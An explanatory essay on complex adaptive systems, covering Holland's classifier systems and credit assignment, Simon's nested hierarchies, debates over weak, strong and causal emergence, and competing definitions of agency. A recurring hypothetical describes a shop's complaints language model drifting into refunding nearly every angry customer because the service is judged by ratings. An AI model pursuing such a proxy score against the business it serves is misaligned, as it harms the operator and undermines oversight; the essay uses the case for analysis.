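# Complex adaptive systems and the emergence of agency in organisations and neural networks

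## What a complex adaptive system is

A complex adaptive system consists of many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to results, and so change the whole. Ant colonies, immune systems, stock markets and firms are common examples. The sociologist Walter Buckley coined the term in 1968. A research field grew up around it after a small group of physicists, economists and biologists began to discuss, in the early 1980s, what such systems have in common (Forrest and Mitchell, *Adaptive Computation*, 2016). Their discussions helped to define the mission of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. The computer scientist John Holland (1929–2015), a member of the group, worked out in detail how the parts of such a system could learn.

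According to some systems theories, agency, the capacity to act towards goals, can arise at several nested levels at once: in parts, in the people or programs made of those parts, and in the organisations made of those people or programs. Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer complaints, and after some months the shop is refunding nearly everyone who writes an angry message, though nobody there chose that policy. An investigator would have to decide whether to look for the actor in the model, the software around it, the manager who judged the service by customer ratings, or the shop as a whole.

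A language model is a large neural network trained to predict text and then trained further to carry out tasks. The network is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, a program feeds passages of text to the network, compares its prediction of the next word fragment with the actual one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. In later stages, the network produces answers or attempts tasks, people or other programs score the results, and similar adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers usually stop adjusting the weights before release.

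The finished model only turns text into more text. The scaffold, which is the software, prompts, tools and memory around the model, lets it act. When the shop's model writes a refund instruction in an agreed format, the scaffold passes the instruction to the payment system and adds the outcome to the text that the model processes next.

### The basic terms in an ant colony

A system is a set of parts that affect one another, so describing any one part requires mentioning the others. In a foraging ant colony, the parts include the ants, the nest, the food and the scent trails between them. Each ant is an agent, meaning something that senses, acts and can adjust what it does. An ant senses a trail, follows it and, if it finds food, lays its own scent on the way home.

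Feedback occurs when the result of an action influences later actions. Positive feedback amplifies a change. Ants returning from a heap of crumbs lay scent on the trail, the stronger scent draws more ants, and those ants add more scent. Negative feedback counteracts a change. Once the crumbs run out, ants return without laying scent, the trail evaporates and fewer ants follow it.

The busy trail is an example of self-organisation, which Anderson (2002), in *Self-Organization in Relation to Several Similar Concepts*, describes as the spontaneous appearance of system-level patterns solely from interactions among a system's subunits. No ant has a plan of the trail. But "solely" is probably too strong for most real cases. Bonabeau (1998), in *Social Insect Colonies as Complex Adaptive Systems*, argued that an account of order in insect colonies must also include external factors and constraints,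 since a colony and its environment may shape each other. The trail, for example, depends a good deal on where the crumbs are.

Adaptation is change in response to results that improves performance. What adapts depends on the timescale. Within an afternoon, the colony can adapt by shifting its foragers from an exhausted food heap to a fresh one, while every ant keeps following the same rules. The rules themselves changed over many generations, as colonies with better foragers left more descendants.

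### Holland's agents

*Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (Holland, 2006) defines a complex adaptive system as one with large numbers of components, often called agents, "that interact and adapt or learn". Holland's agents act at the same time and influence one another by sending signals. Each agent is a set of condition-action rules of the form IF this signal is present, THEN do that. The action may be a movement in the world or another signal, which can trigger other rules in the same agent or in its neighbours.

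Holland turned this into a working program, the classifier system. In its simplest version, a signal is a string of ones and zeros, and a condition is a string that may also contain #, which matches either digit. The signal 10011 satisfies the condition 1#### but not 0####. Detectors translate the agent's surroundings into signals, and effectors translate signals into actions. The agent also has reservoirs that represent needs, such as food, and drain at a steady rate. Its performance is measured by how well it keeps them full.

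Jacob's university course slides, *Classifier Systems*, give a toy example of a frog with three rules. The frog flees a moving object, pursues one that is also off the ground, small and near, and does neither if that object is also striped. The broad rule serves as a default, and the narrower ones handle exceptions to it. Together, the rules sort objects into classes (threat, meal, probable wasp) and attach an expectation to each.

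Holland called this an internal model, a stored structure that lets an agent act on what is likely to happen next. He distinguished tacit models from overt ones (Smith and Bedau, 2000, *Is Echo a Complex Adaptive System?*). A bacterium that swims up a chemical gradient has a tacit model, because it acts as if food lies in that direction without working this out. A chess player who tries out moves mentally has an overt one. Internal models also let expectations have effects of their own. For example, an expected oil shortage can raise prices even if the shortage never comes (Psych Safety, *Complex Adaptive Systems*, a summary of Holland's ideas).

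An agent cannot store a separate rule for every situation, since new situations keep arriving. Holland proposed that agents instead combine building blocks, groups of rules or traits that have proved useful, in new ways. His favourite biological example was the Krebs cycle, a loop of eight proteins found in oxygen-using organisms from bacteria to elephants. A classifier system produces new rules with a genetic algorithm, a search method that Holland invented and modelled on breeding. It takes strong rules as parents, exchanges parts between them, and replaces weak rules with the offspring. Holland wrote that purely random new rules would do no better than random instructions inserted into a computer program.

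### How credit travels back along a chain

All this depends on knowing which rules are strong, which is hard to work out. Credit assignment is the problem of identifying which earlier actions or parts deserve credit for a later result. For example, a chess player knows at the end of a game whether they won or lost, but learns very little about which of forty moves decided it. The problem is hardest for "stage-setting" actions, which bring no reward themselves but make a later reward possible.

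Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, treated the rules as middlemen in a market. Each rule has a numerical strength. When several rules match the current signals, each makes a bid, and the highest bidders become active. The bid is c × r × s, where s is the rule's strength, r measures how specific its condition is, and c is a constant well below one, such as 1/8. The program subtracts the bid from the winner's strength and adds it to the strength of the winner's "suppliers", the rules that sent the signals it matched. If the winner's signal then activates another rule, the winner receives that rule's bid. Reward from outside goes only to the rules that are active when it arrives.

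In Grefenstette's (1988) simplified version, from *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, each bid is a fixed share of a rule's strength, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow. For example, a frog might have three rules that always become active in order. Rule A sends the frog to the pond when it is hungry, rule B makes it sit still once it is there, and rule C makes it strike when a fly comes close. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength, and catching the fly adds 50 to C's strength. A has no supplier among the rules, so its bid leaves the chain.

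In the first round each rule bids 10. A receives B's 10 and B receives C's 10, so both break even. C loses 10 and gains the payoff of 50, which raises its strength to 140. In the second round C therefore bids 14, and B loses 10 and gains 14, which raises its strength to 104. In the third round B bids 10.4, so A's strength rises for the first time.

| After round | Rule A (go to pond) | Rule B (sit still) | Rule C (strike) |
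|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| 10 | 128.1 | 205.6 | 360.5 |
| 20 | 229.2 | 343.3 | 451.4 |
| 50 | 455.3 | 486.5 | 497.9 |

All three strengths are approaching 500, where a tenth of C's strength equals the payoff of 50. Grefenstette proved more generally that every rule in a chain has the same strength at equilibrium. A rule's strength stops changing only when it gives up as much as it receives, so its bid must equal the next rule's bid. Because each rule bids the same fraction of its strength, equal bids mean equal strengths. He added that real systems are unlikely to reach equilibrium, because payoffs vary and one rule may belong to several chains. Even so, the rule that sent the frog to the pond ends up with nearly as much credit as the rule that caught the fly, without any part of the program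 recording the whole sequence.

The procedure also eliminates rules that send a useful signal without taking the action that should accompany it. For example, a rule D might send the same signal as A without moving the frog. Rule B needs both the signal and the pond, so B usually stays inactive after D. D then loses the strength it bid and receives none in return, so it gradually weakens.

The main weakness is that credit moves back slowly, one step per repetition, so a rule that helps prepare for the payoff n steps ahead gains nothing until about n repetitions have passed. Holland thought this less serious than it looks, because a general rule can stay active across many steps. His example was a "going home" rule that is active from the start of the journey to the arrival, so it gains as soon as the payoff comes. The next time the rule that starts the journey is used, the "going home" rule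 passes it part of that gain.

Another way to divide the credit is what Grefenstette called profit sharing, in which every rule active during an episode gets the same share of the final reward. The frog's three rules would all stand at 140 after one round. This is much faster, but someone has to decide where an episode begins and ends. If a reward arrives halfway through a chess game and closes the episode, an early move gets no credit for what it made possible afterwards. Forrest and Mitchell describe classifier systems as a forerunner of modern reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. Learning methods have advanced since the 1980s, but the problem of tracing a result back through many contributors remains, both in these methods and in the shop with its runaway refunds.

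### From agents to larger agents

Holland also held that agents combine into larger agents, as cells make up bodies and individuals make up economies, and he called this aggregation. In his 2006 paper he described every complex adaptive system as a hierarchy of boundaries within boundaries. He argued that these boundaries matter because nothing has an individual history without them, and selection cannot act without individual histories.

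The evidence for this part of the theory is weaker. Holland built a simulation called Echo partly to explore it. Echo's agents are strings of letters that gather resources, fight, trade and mate, depending on whether one agent's outward markers match another's conditions. Smith and Bedau ran Echo thousands of times, many of them for a million generations. The populations settled into simple trading, nearly always in a single resource, with occasional bursts of combat. Mutation produced many different genomes but no comparable variety of behaviour, and no hierarchy of larger agents appeared.

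Forrest and Mitchell describe the same model more favourably, reporting that Echo's agents formed trading relationships, symbiotic groups and interdependent organisations, and that the populations reproduced a known ecological pattern in which most species are rare. Smith and Bedau acknowledged that their findings were somewhat at odds with earlier publications, and some of the difference may come from their use of a later, simplified version of the software. But they were looking for small agents becoming parts of a bigger one, and a realistic count of rare and common species is not evidence of that. Holland himself wrote six years later that no theory or general model yet explained which mechanisms are sufficient for boundaries to form, so his theory describes how boundaries form in nature without deriving it.

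Simulation was more successful at identifying possible causes. In the early 1990s Holland and others at Santa Fe built an artificial stock market in which the traders learned to forecast prices, in place of the fully rational traders of standard economic theory. According to Forrest and Mitchell, the model reproduced several otherwise puzzling features of real markets. This makes learning traders a possible cause of those features but does not establish that they are the actual cause, a limit Holland acknowledged when he said that models of this kind define "possibilities not actualities".

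### Complicated, changing and adaptive

A jet engine is complicated, with thousands of parts, but an engineer can test many of them separately and combine the results because no part changes its own behaviour in response to the others. Holland wrote that studying the parts and adding up their behaviours does not work for a complex system, and that the interactions need study as well. His mathematical reason was that IF/THEN behaviour jumps at thresholds, so the linear approximations that make many equations solvable fit it badly. In an adaptive system the rules also change, so steady states are usually short-lived.

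Adaptation in Holland's sense needs some measure of performance and some process that favours what scores well on it. For the frog, the measure is food. For a firm, it might be profit or another figure that managers watch, and these measures can conflict. A thunderstorm has many interacting parts and changes constantly, but it is not adaptive, since nothing in it retains a change because the change worked.

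Researchers have not agreed on a single definition. Forrest and Mitchell report a consensus on typical properties, including nonlinear interactions, nested scales and rules that keep adjusting, but call the list "far from a formal characterization". Holland did not think the lack of a definition mattered much, since biology has advanced rapidly without a sharp definition of life.

The choice of definition matters when asking who acted. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann, another member of the Santa Fe circle, defined a complex adaptive system as one that takes in information about its surroundings and its interactions with them, finds regularities, condenses these into a "schema" or model, and acts on it. In the passage that *Murray on CAS* reprints, he added that several schemata compete and that real-world results influence which one prevails. This definition doesn't require a system to contain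 many agents. In a 1997 interview for Web of Stories, Gell-Mann said that he used "complex adaptive system" for what Holland called an adaptive agent. By Holland's definition, the shop is the system and its staff and software are agents within it, whereas by Gell-Mann's, a single employee is a complex adaptive system, and the shop is one too only if it has schemata of its own.

Gell-Mann thought that organisations often do. He complained in the same interview that most models of society contained only separate individuals or households with simple economic motives, and he wanted schemata for the village and the nation too. One team had modelled drivers who bought a cleaner, more expensive car once pollution made them ill. He objected that real drivers would leave that purchase to other people, and that changing the outcome would take a government tax break.

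In *Two Meanings of Complex Adaptive Systems*, Wilson (2016) makes a related distinction between a system that is adaptive as a whole, such as a brain or an ant colony, and a system whose members each follow adaptive strategies, such as an ecosystem of many species. His general rule is that a system becomes adaptive as a whole only if selection operates at the level of the whole, and that selection at lower levels tends to undermine adaptation of the whole. By this rule, if the shop's complaints team keeps whichever prompts get the best customer ratings, and nobody checks those prompts against the shop's accounts, the team will get better at earning ratings but may well make the shop less able to stay in business.

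## Levels, nesting and emergence

The complaints team is part of the shop, and the people in the team are made of organs and cells. Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped to found artificial intelligence, thought that most complex systems have this nested form. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) uses "hierarchy" for any system of subsystems that have subsystems of their own, down to a lowest level that the investigator chooses to treat as elementary. This definition includes chains of command, but also books, which consist of chapters, paragraphs and sentences, and societies, which consist of families, villages and larger groups. Simon suggested finding the groups in a society by charting who talks to whom and looking for dense clusters. These clusters may not match the official organisation chart.

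### The two watchmakers

Simon used a parable to explain why nesting is so common. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of 1,000 parts each, and customers keep phoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. Each watch takes him 111 small jobs (100 + 10 + 1), and when the phone rings he loses only his work on the current job.

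Suppose each man has a 1 in 100 chance of being interrupted by a call whenever he adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row undisturbed, which has a probability of 0.99^1000, or about 43 in a million. Hora needs only ten undisturbed steps at a time, and about 90% of his attempts succeed. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. This is roughly double the true figure, because Simon counted five steps for each of Hora's attempts, although most succeed and take the full ten. Tempus needs an average of about 2.3 million steps per watch and Hora about 1,170, a ratio of about 2,000. At one step a minute, Hora needs just under twenty hours and Tempus more than four years without a break.

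Hora's advantage depends heavily on how frequent the interruptions are. If the chance of a call were 1 in 10,000, Tempus would be about 5% faster, because he has 1,000 pieces to put in place and Hora has 1,110.

Simon concluded that nested forms predominate in nature because they are the complex forms that have had time to evolve. This requires no watchmaker, because parts can meet at random and the stable combinations last longer. He warned against taking his numerical estimate seriously, and his argument shows only that nesting speeds up assembly if stable intermediate forms exist and disturbances are common. Neither his argument nor Holland's theory explains why such stable forms exist.

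The parable also has no bearing on whether a nested whole can act towards goals, which a watch cannot do. A whole at a higher level is not necessarily more capable than its parts either. De Florio (2018), in *A few reflections on the quality of emergence in complex collective systems*, classified a society as "less evolved" than its members because they can learn and adapt, while the society as a whole only reacts to feedback. This classification is a stipulation rather than a finding, but it is a useful warning against assuming that a firm must be at least as capable an agent as its staff.

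### Nearly decomposable systems

Simon's other main idea is that in many nested systems, the parts of a subsystem affect one another strongly but affect the parts of other subsystems only weakly. He called such systems nearly decomposable.

His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is nearly uniform. So in the short run each room settles almost independently, and in the long run it affects the other rooms only through its average temperature. Once the rooms have settled, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the building's slow changes.

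In a firm, departments act like the rooms, since colleagues in the same department generally deal with each other more than with outsiders. If the shop's finance office sees only the monthly total of refunds, an analyst can predict its reaction from that total without reading any complaints. The total is no longer enough if the complaints staff and the finance clerks message each other all day about individual cases.

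Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were common in nature, but he noted that this impression might be biased. People may understand the world because it is hierarchic, or it may look hierarchic because they fail to notice or understand the parts that are not. He thought the first explanation was "at least half the truth".

### Weak and strong emergence

Emergence occurs when a whole has a property or pattern that its parts lack. In weak emergence, someone who knew everything about the parts and their interactions could derive the property, though often only by simulation. A programmer who knew the ants' rules and the position of every crumb could reproduce the foraging trail by running the rules step by step, and there might be no quicker way. Simon held a view of this kind, writing that "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist".

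The main objection is that weak emergence depends on the observer. Ryan (2006), in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, argued that a property of this kind stops being emergent as soon as somebody finds the calculation that links it to the parts. The runaway refunds would then be emergent for the manager, who did not see them coming, but not for an engineer who had simulated them. (Researchers who write of "emergent abilities" in language models usually mean something else again, a skill that larger models have and smaller ones lack.)

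Strong emergence is a claim about the world, namely that the whole has causal powers of its own, which nobody could deduce even from complete knowledge of the parts. Several philosophers, including C. D. Broad, defended versions of this in the 1920s. In *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Jessica Wilson (2024) describes emergence more generally as a combination of dependence and autonomy. On this account, a mind depends on its brain at every moment but is distinct from it and has effects of its own. Wilson treats both "weak" and "strong" emergence as real in this sense, so her weak emergence is more ambitious than the kind Ryan criticised.

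The main objection to strong emergence is the exclusion argument. If the neurons in someone's brain are enough to make their arm rise, their decision to raise it plays no further part in causing the movement. Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017) summarises the objection as double-counting, since causal power at two scales would be "twice what the world needs".

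Everyday explanations do not need strong emergence. In his 2017 blog post *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted both that physics fixes the behaviour of the particles in his nose, or at least the probabilities, and that he scratched his nose because it itched. Similarly, saying that the shop paid refunds because the manager wanted high ratings does not imply that the shop has any power beyond those of its people, software and customers.

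### Scope and resolution

Systems theorists usually describe emergence in terms of levels, such as micro, meso and macro. Ryan objected that this is circular, because they identify the levels by the emergent properties found there. He proposed describing any observation by its scope and resolution instead. Scope is the set of components and the period the observer includes. Resolution is the finest difference the observer can distinguish.

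If two descriptions differ only in resolution, the coarser one can be computed from the finer one and so contains nothing new. But widening the scope can reveal a property that no amount of detail about a smaller set would show. One of Ryan's examples is a method for sharing a secret number among several people. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives one point on the line. A single point, however precisely measured, is compatible with every possible height, but any two points fix the line and reveal the secret.

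Ryan applied the same idea to behaviour. The ability to open a door belongs to the key and the lock together, though people often mistakenly attribute it to the key alone. Similarly, if the shop's refund pattern depends partly on customers who learn that anger gets them refunds and a manager who judges the service by its ratings, an engineer could study the language model in any detail and never find the pattern. Ryan advised starting from the property, looking for the smallest set of components that still has it, and drawing the system's boundary around that set.

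This seems the more useful approach to the shop because it gives the investigator a test, which is to leave out one component at a time and see whether the refunds still climb. The test is less exact than it sounds. Ryan acknowledged that a property may be only partly present, that a poor choice of components can make the scope look wider than it is, and that social systems have no obvious finest resolution. His definition also leaves open how much a whole influences what happens next.

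### Effective information

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced a measure of causal influence, called effective information, in 2001. In 2013 Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi used it to compare descriptions of the same system at different scales. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, set out the approach in a simpler form. Effective information is the number of bits that a system's next state carries about its present state when an experimenter sets the present state at random, with every state equally likely. One bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The calculation is a subtraction:

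effective information = uncertainty about the next state − average uncertainty that remains once the starting state is known

Hoel's four-state example works like a delivery van with four depots. From any of the three northern depots, the van goes overnight to one of those three at random, possibly the same one. From the southern depot it never moves. An experimenter starts the van at each depot equally often and notes where it is the next day. The van turns up at each depot a quarter of the time, so the uncertainty about its location is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the experimenter knows the van started in the north, three equally likely depots remain, and the uncertainty is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. If it started in the south, no uncertainty remains. Three quarters of the starts are in the north, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits.

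The experimenter can also ignore the depots and record only the region, north or south. The van never changes region, so today's region determines tomorrow's.

| | Four depots | Two regions |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next state | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Average left once the start is known | 1.19 bits | 0 bits |
| Effective information | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |

The coarser description scores higher. Hoel called this kind of gain causal emergence and compared it to an error-correcting code. Someone using the van's location to send a 12-bit message could encode two bits a day in the choice of depot and finish in six days, but with many errors. Encoding one bit a day in the choice of region would take twelve days, but the message would arrive intact.

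A gain can also occur without randomness when several states lead to the same next state, since the outcome then reveals less about the starting state. Hoel's example was a fully deterministic network of six logic gates, which had 2.43 bits at the level of single gates and 3 bits after suitable grouping.

### The choice of interventions

Aaronson objected that the gain is "a normalization issue". The experimenter who places the van at each depot equally often puts it in the north three quarters of the time. The experimenter who thinks in regions puts it in the north half the time. These are different experiments, and if both descriptions have to use the same one, the gain disappears:

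| How the experimenter places the van | Four depots | Two regions |
|---|---|---|
| Each depot equally often (1/4 each) | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Each region equally often (1/6 for each northern depot, 1/2 for the southern) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel's comparison is between the 0.81 for depots in the upper row and the 1 for regions in the lower row. Within either row, the finer description is never worse. Aaronson pointed out that this holds in general, because anyone who knows the exact state can work out the coarse state.

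Hoel replied in *A primer on causal emergence* that each scale needs its own randomised trial. People test whether a switch controls a lamp by trying "up" and "down" equally often. Aaronson's rule would instead require them to weight each position by the number of atomic arrangements that correspond to it. Hoel later added that prediction differs from causation. The exact positions of all the particles in a room would predict a thermostat's reading, but they are not necessary for it, since many other arrangements would produce the same reading.

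The reply is a good defence of testing switches by flipping them, and it justifies the score of 1 bit for the two regions. It is less convincing as a defence of comparing that score with 0.81, because the difference still comes from changing the experiment. Hoel conceded in the same reply that a better measure of causation might not show the effect. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, then found the effect with many other measures, but all of these also require choosing how often to make each intervention.

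Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, raised the separate problem that the method can merge states with quite different effects. They compared this to total cholesterol. If its two main components have opposite effects on the heart, "raise total cholesterol" is ambiguous, because the result depends on the mixture. In one of their three-state systems, the first state stays put 70% of the time, while the second stays put 50% of the time and moves to the first 40% of the time. Merging the two raises effective information from 0.6787 to 0.6788 bits, so Hoel's method merges them. Eberhardt and Lee preferred to group only states with the same or nearly the same effects. This rule needs no assumption about how often anyone intervenes, and it allows the van's three northern depots to be grouped, since the chances for tomorrow are the same from each.

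### Later versions of the theory

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) changed the measure to determinism (how reliably a state leads to one particular next state) plus specificity (how rarely different states lead to the same one), minus 1. This equals the old measure in bits divided by the maximum possible for the description, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two.

Hoel argued that gains on the new score no longer depend on equal weights at every scale, and the van example supports him. If the experimenter places the van at each depot equally often for both descriptions, both carry 0.81 bits, but the scores are 0.81/2 = 0.41 for the depots and 0.81/1 = 0.81 for the regions. The gain survives Aaronson's objection because of this division. Knowing the region gives no more information about tomorrow than knowing the depot, but it involves fewer distinctions that are irrelevant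 to the outcome. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) accordingly treats causal emergence as a compression of causal structure across scales. Hoel holds that it is more than compression, and this remains disputed.

The revision also allows several scales to contribute at once, whereas the original theory picked a single best scale, which fitted badly with nested systems. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, compared every possible way of grouping a system's states and kept the groupings that scored higher than all the finer ones beneath them. One of their systems had a source state, two states forming a cycle and two end states. Of its 52 possible groupings, only five added anything, and the one that separated source, cycle and end states added the most. Some systems were "top-heavy", with most of the gain in very coarse descriptions,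 and others were "bottom-heavy".

This work is still far from being applicable to an organisation. Even eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and the largest systems that Jansma and Hoel studied had 40 states, with every transition probability known in advance. Nobody knows these probabilities for a firm. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey, notes that researchers rarely know both the fine-grained dynamics and the right grouping. Other researchers are revising the theory in different ways. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), some now also require the coarse states to predict the fine ones to a set accuracy. *Emergence* (2025), a review, describes a rival definition by Fernando Rosas and colleagues that does not depend on a choice of grouping. Researchers have since tried related measures on groups of language models.

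### A test for higher levels

A more modest test for firms and large neural networks is whether describing a higher level improves prediction or intervention. If it does, the level belongs in the explanation, even if we haven't settled where causal power resides.

Perfect knowledge of the parts would always predict at least as well as a higher-level description, so the fair comparison is with what an investigator can measure and compute about the parts. By that standard, a single thermometer in each of Simon's rooms is good enough. For intervention, the description must refer to something that people can change with much the same result whichever way they change it. Total cholesterol fails this test if its components have opposite effects, because the result then depends on which component changes.

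In the shop, an investigator might describe the complaints team as pursuing high ratings. This implies that refunds would climb again if the shop replaced its language model but kept judging the team by ratings. It also implies that refunds would fall if the manager judged the team differently, even with the old model in place. If both happen, the team-level description has helped explain the refunds. If replacing the model ends the problem for good, the cause was probably in the model, and the team's supposed goal was only a label. The investigator should also include the same facts about ratings and customers in the rival, model-level account. Otherwise the team-level account may do better only because it covers more.

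## What makes something an agent

An investigator who says that a complaints team pursues high ratings is treating the team as an agent. The loose definition of an agent that fits an ant is little help in deciding whether a team or a firm is one. Some researchers ask whether attributing goals to a thing helps predict its behaviour. Others ask how the thing keeps itself going, or how it would respond if its actions had different effects. These criteria lead to conflicting conclusions about whether a thermostat, a bacterium, an ant colony or a firm is an agent.

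### The intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett examined systems whose behaviour people can sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, a method he later called the intentional stance. The predictor assumes that the system is rational, works out what it should believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. Someone playing chess against a computer does this when they expect it to protect its queen. They could instead take the physical stance and calculate from the machine's physical properties, or take the design stance and reason from how its makers meant it to work, but either would usually take much longer.

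On this criterion, anything that the intentional stance predicts well is an agent, whatever is going on inside it. Dennett allowed people to take the stance even towards a thermostat, and to say that it closed the switch at noon because it perceived the room was below 65 degrees and wanted the room at 65.

The usual objection is that this would make too many things agents. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out that a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°C", and that a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. A mathematical version of the problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program observes behaviour and tries to infer which rewards it serves. A reward of zero for every outcome fits any behaviour, because then no action is worse than any other. Behaviour alone therefore cannot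 identify a goal, so the observer has to add an assumption, such as a preference for simple explanations.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett offered a good reply in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. Under his "unity condition", we can attribute a goal to something only if doing so unites behaviour that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. Saying that it wants food covers all of these cases, while probably no one chemical process covers all of them and nothing else. In a thermostat, one mechanism explains everything that the supposed desire explains, so the desire is redundant.

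Under Bennett's condition, the observer still judges agency from outside. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) calls this circular, because the observer identifies agency by behaviour even though behaviour can mislead people about what produces it.

### Systems that produce themselves

In the early 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined living things by their internal organisation, which they called autopoiesis, or self-production. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) describes an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces components, which continually regenerate the network and make it a distinct unit. In a cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to go on reacting. Outside events can trigger changes in the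 cell, but its own structure determines what those changes are. Varela later generalised the idea to non-biological systems, and the systems theorist Maurice Yolles adapted it to organisations.

Self-production, or autopoiesis, may not be enough for agency. According to Tomczyk, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that a system could keep producing itself in steady conditions but be unable to compensate when they worsened. He called the missing ability adaptivity. It comes in degrees, whereas he regarded autopoiesis as all or nothing.

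Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions for an agent:

- **Individuality.** The system itself marks the boundary between it and its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is an active source of what passes between it and its surroundings.
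- **Normativity.** The system regulates this activity by norms of its own, so it can succeed or fail. A planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity.

Asymmetry was the hardest to define. Barandiaran and his co-authors first considered requiring an agent to supply the energy for its actions, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. They also considered statistical measures of influence, but a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in nearly the same way. They settled on the ability to change the conditions of the interaction:

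dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, since each side influences the other. The third adds that, during some period T, the system's own state changes some of the conditions, p. For example, a diver's muscles push off from the edge, which changes the conditions from solid ground to free fall. Gravity then does nearly all the work, but the dive is still the diver's action.

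Each condition excludes something that the others allow. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their tremors, but the tremors follow no norm. A kitten benefits when its mother pulls it close for warmth, but the mother does the pulling. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

The full definition derives these conditions from one kind of organisation. An agent is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated from the network. The network also depends on outside conditions, and it changes how it interacts with its environment in ways that help maintain some of its own processes. Its norms come from what it needs to continue. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) has since traced this kind of organisation from the first self-maintaining protocells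 to human autonomy.

Barandiaran and colleagues argue that, under their definition, life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, because the processes in the network could also be patterns of brain activity or social habits. Tomczyk agrees, and argues that groups, and people working closely with a device, can meet the conditions without being alive as wholes, though they do so thanks to their living members. The definition therefore leaves room for an agent with no living parts, but neither work gives a convincing example of one.

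### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A system that reacts to events but would keep the same rule is not an agent. The definition does not require a system to be alive or to maintain itself.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of reaching the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30.

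| What the experimenter sets up | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cheese usually on the left | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Cheese usually on the right, but the mouse slips 75% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A mouse will start choosing left once it has had enough trials to learn about either change. By contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe will not grow if someone widens the pipe.

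The method can also separate ends from means. Suppose the experimenter stops the mouse's final position from affecting whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is, its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues proved that a series of such experiments can correctly identify the decisions in a system and the goals behind them. The proof assumes, among other things, that every agent chooses optimally and can respond to each change, which is only roughly true of real mice and firms.

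A thermostat fails the test. If an engineer converts the heater into a cooler, the thermostat will keep turning it on when the room is cold. Designers who knew about the conversion would have built a different thermostat, however, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning similarly. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes. (Whether this applies to language models is less clear, since they can alter their behaviour in response to new text.)

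### A system's summary of itself

In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) return to internal organisation and look for a loop with two steps. In the first step, which they call internal coarse-graining, a system compresses the details of its many parts into a few summary variables. In the second, downward causation, these variables constrain what the parts do next. They mean only that the organisation of the whole limits the parts' options, not that the whole exerts some new physical force.

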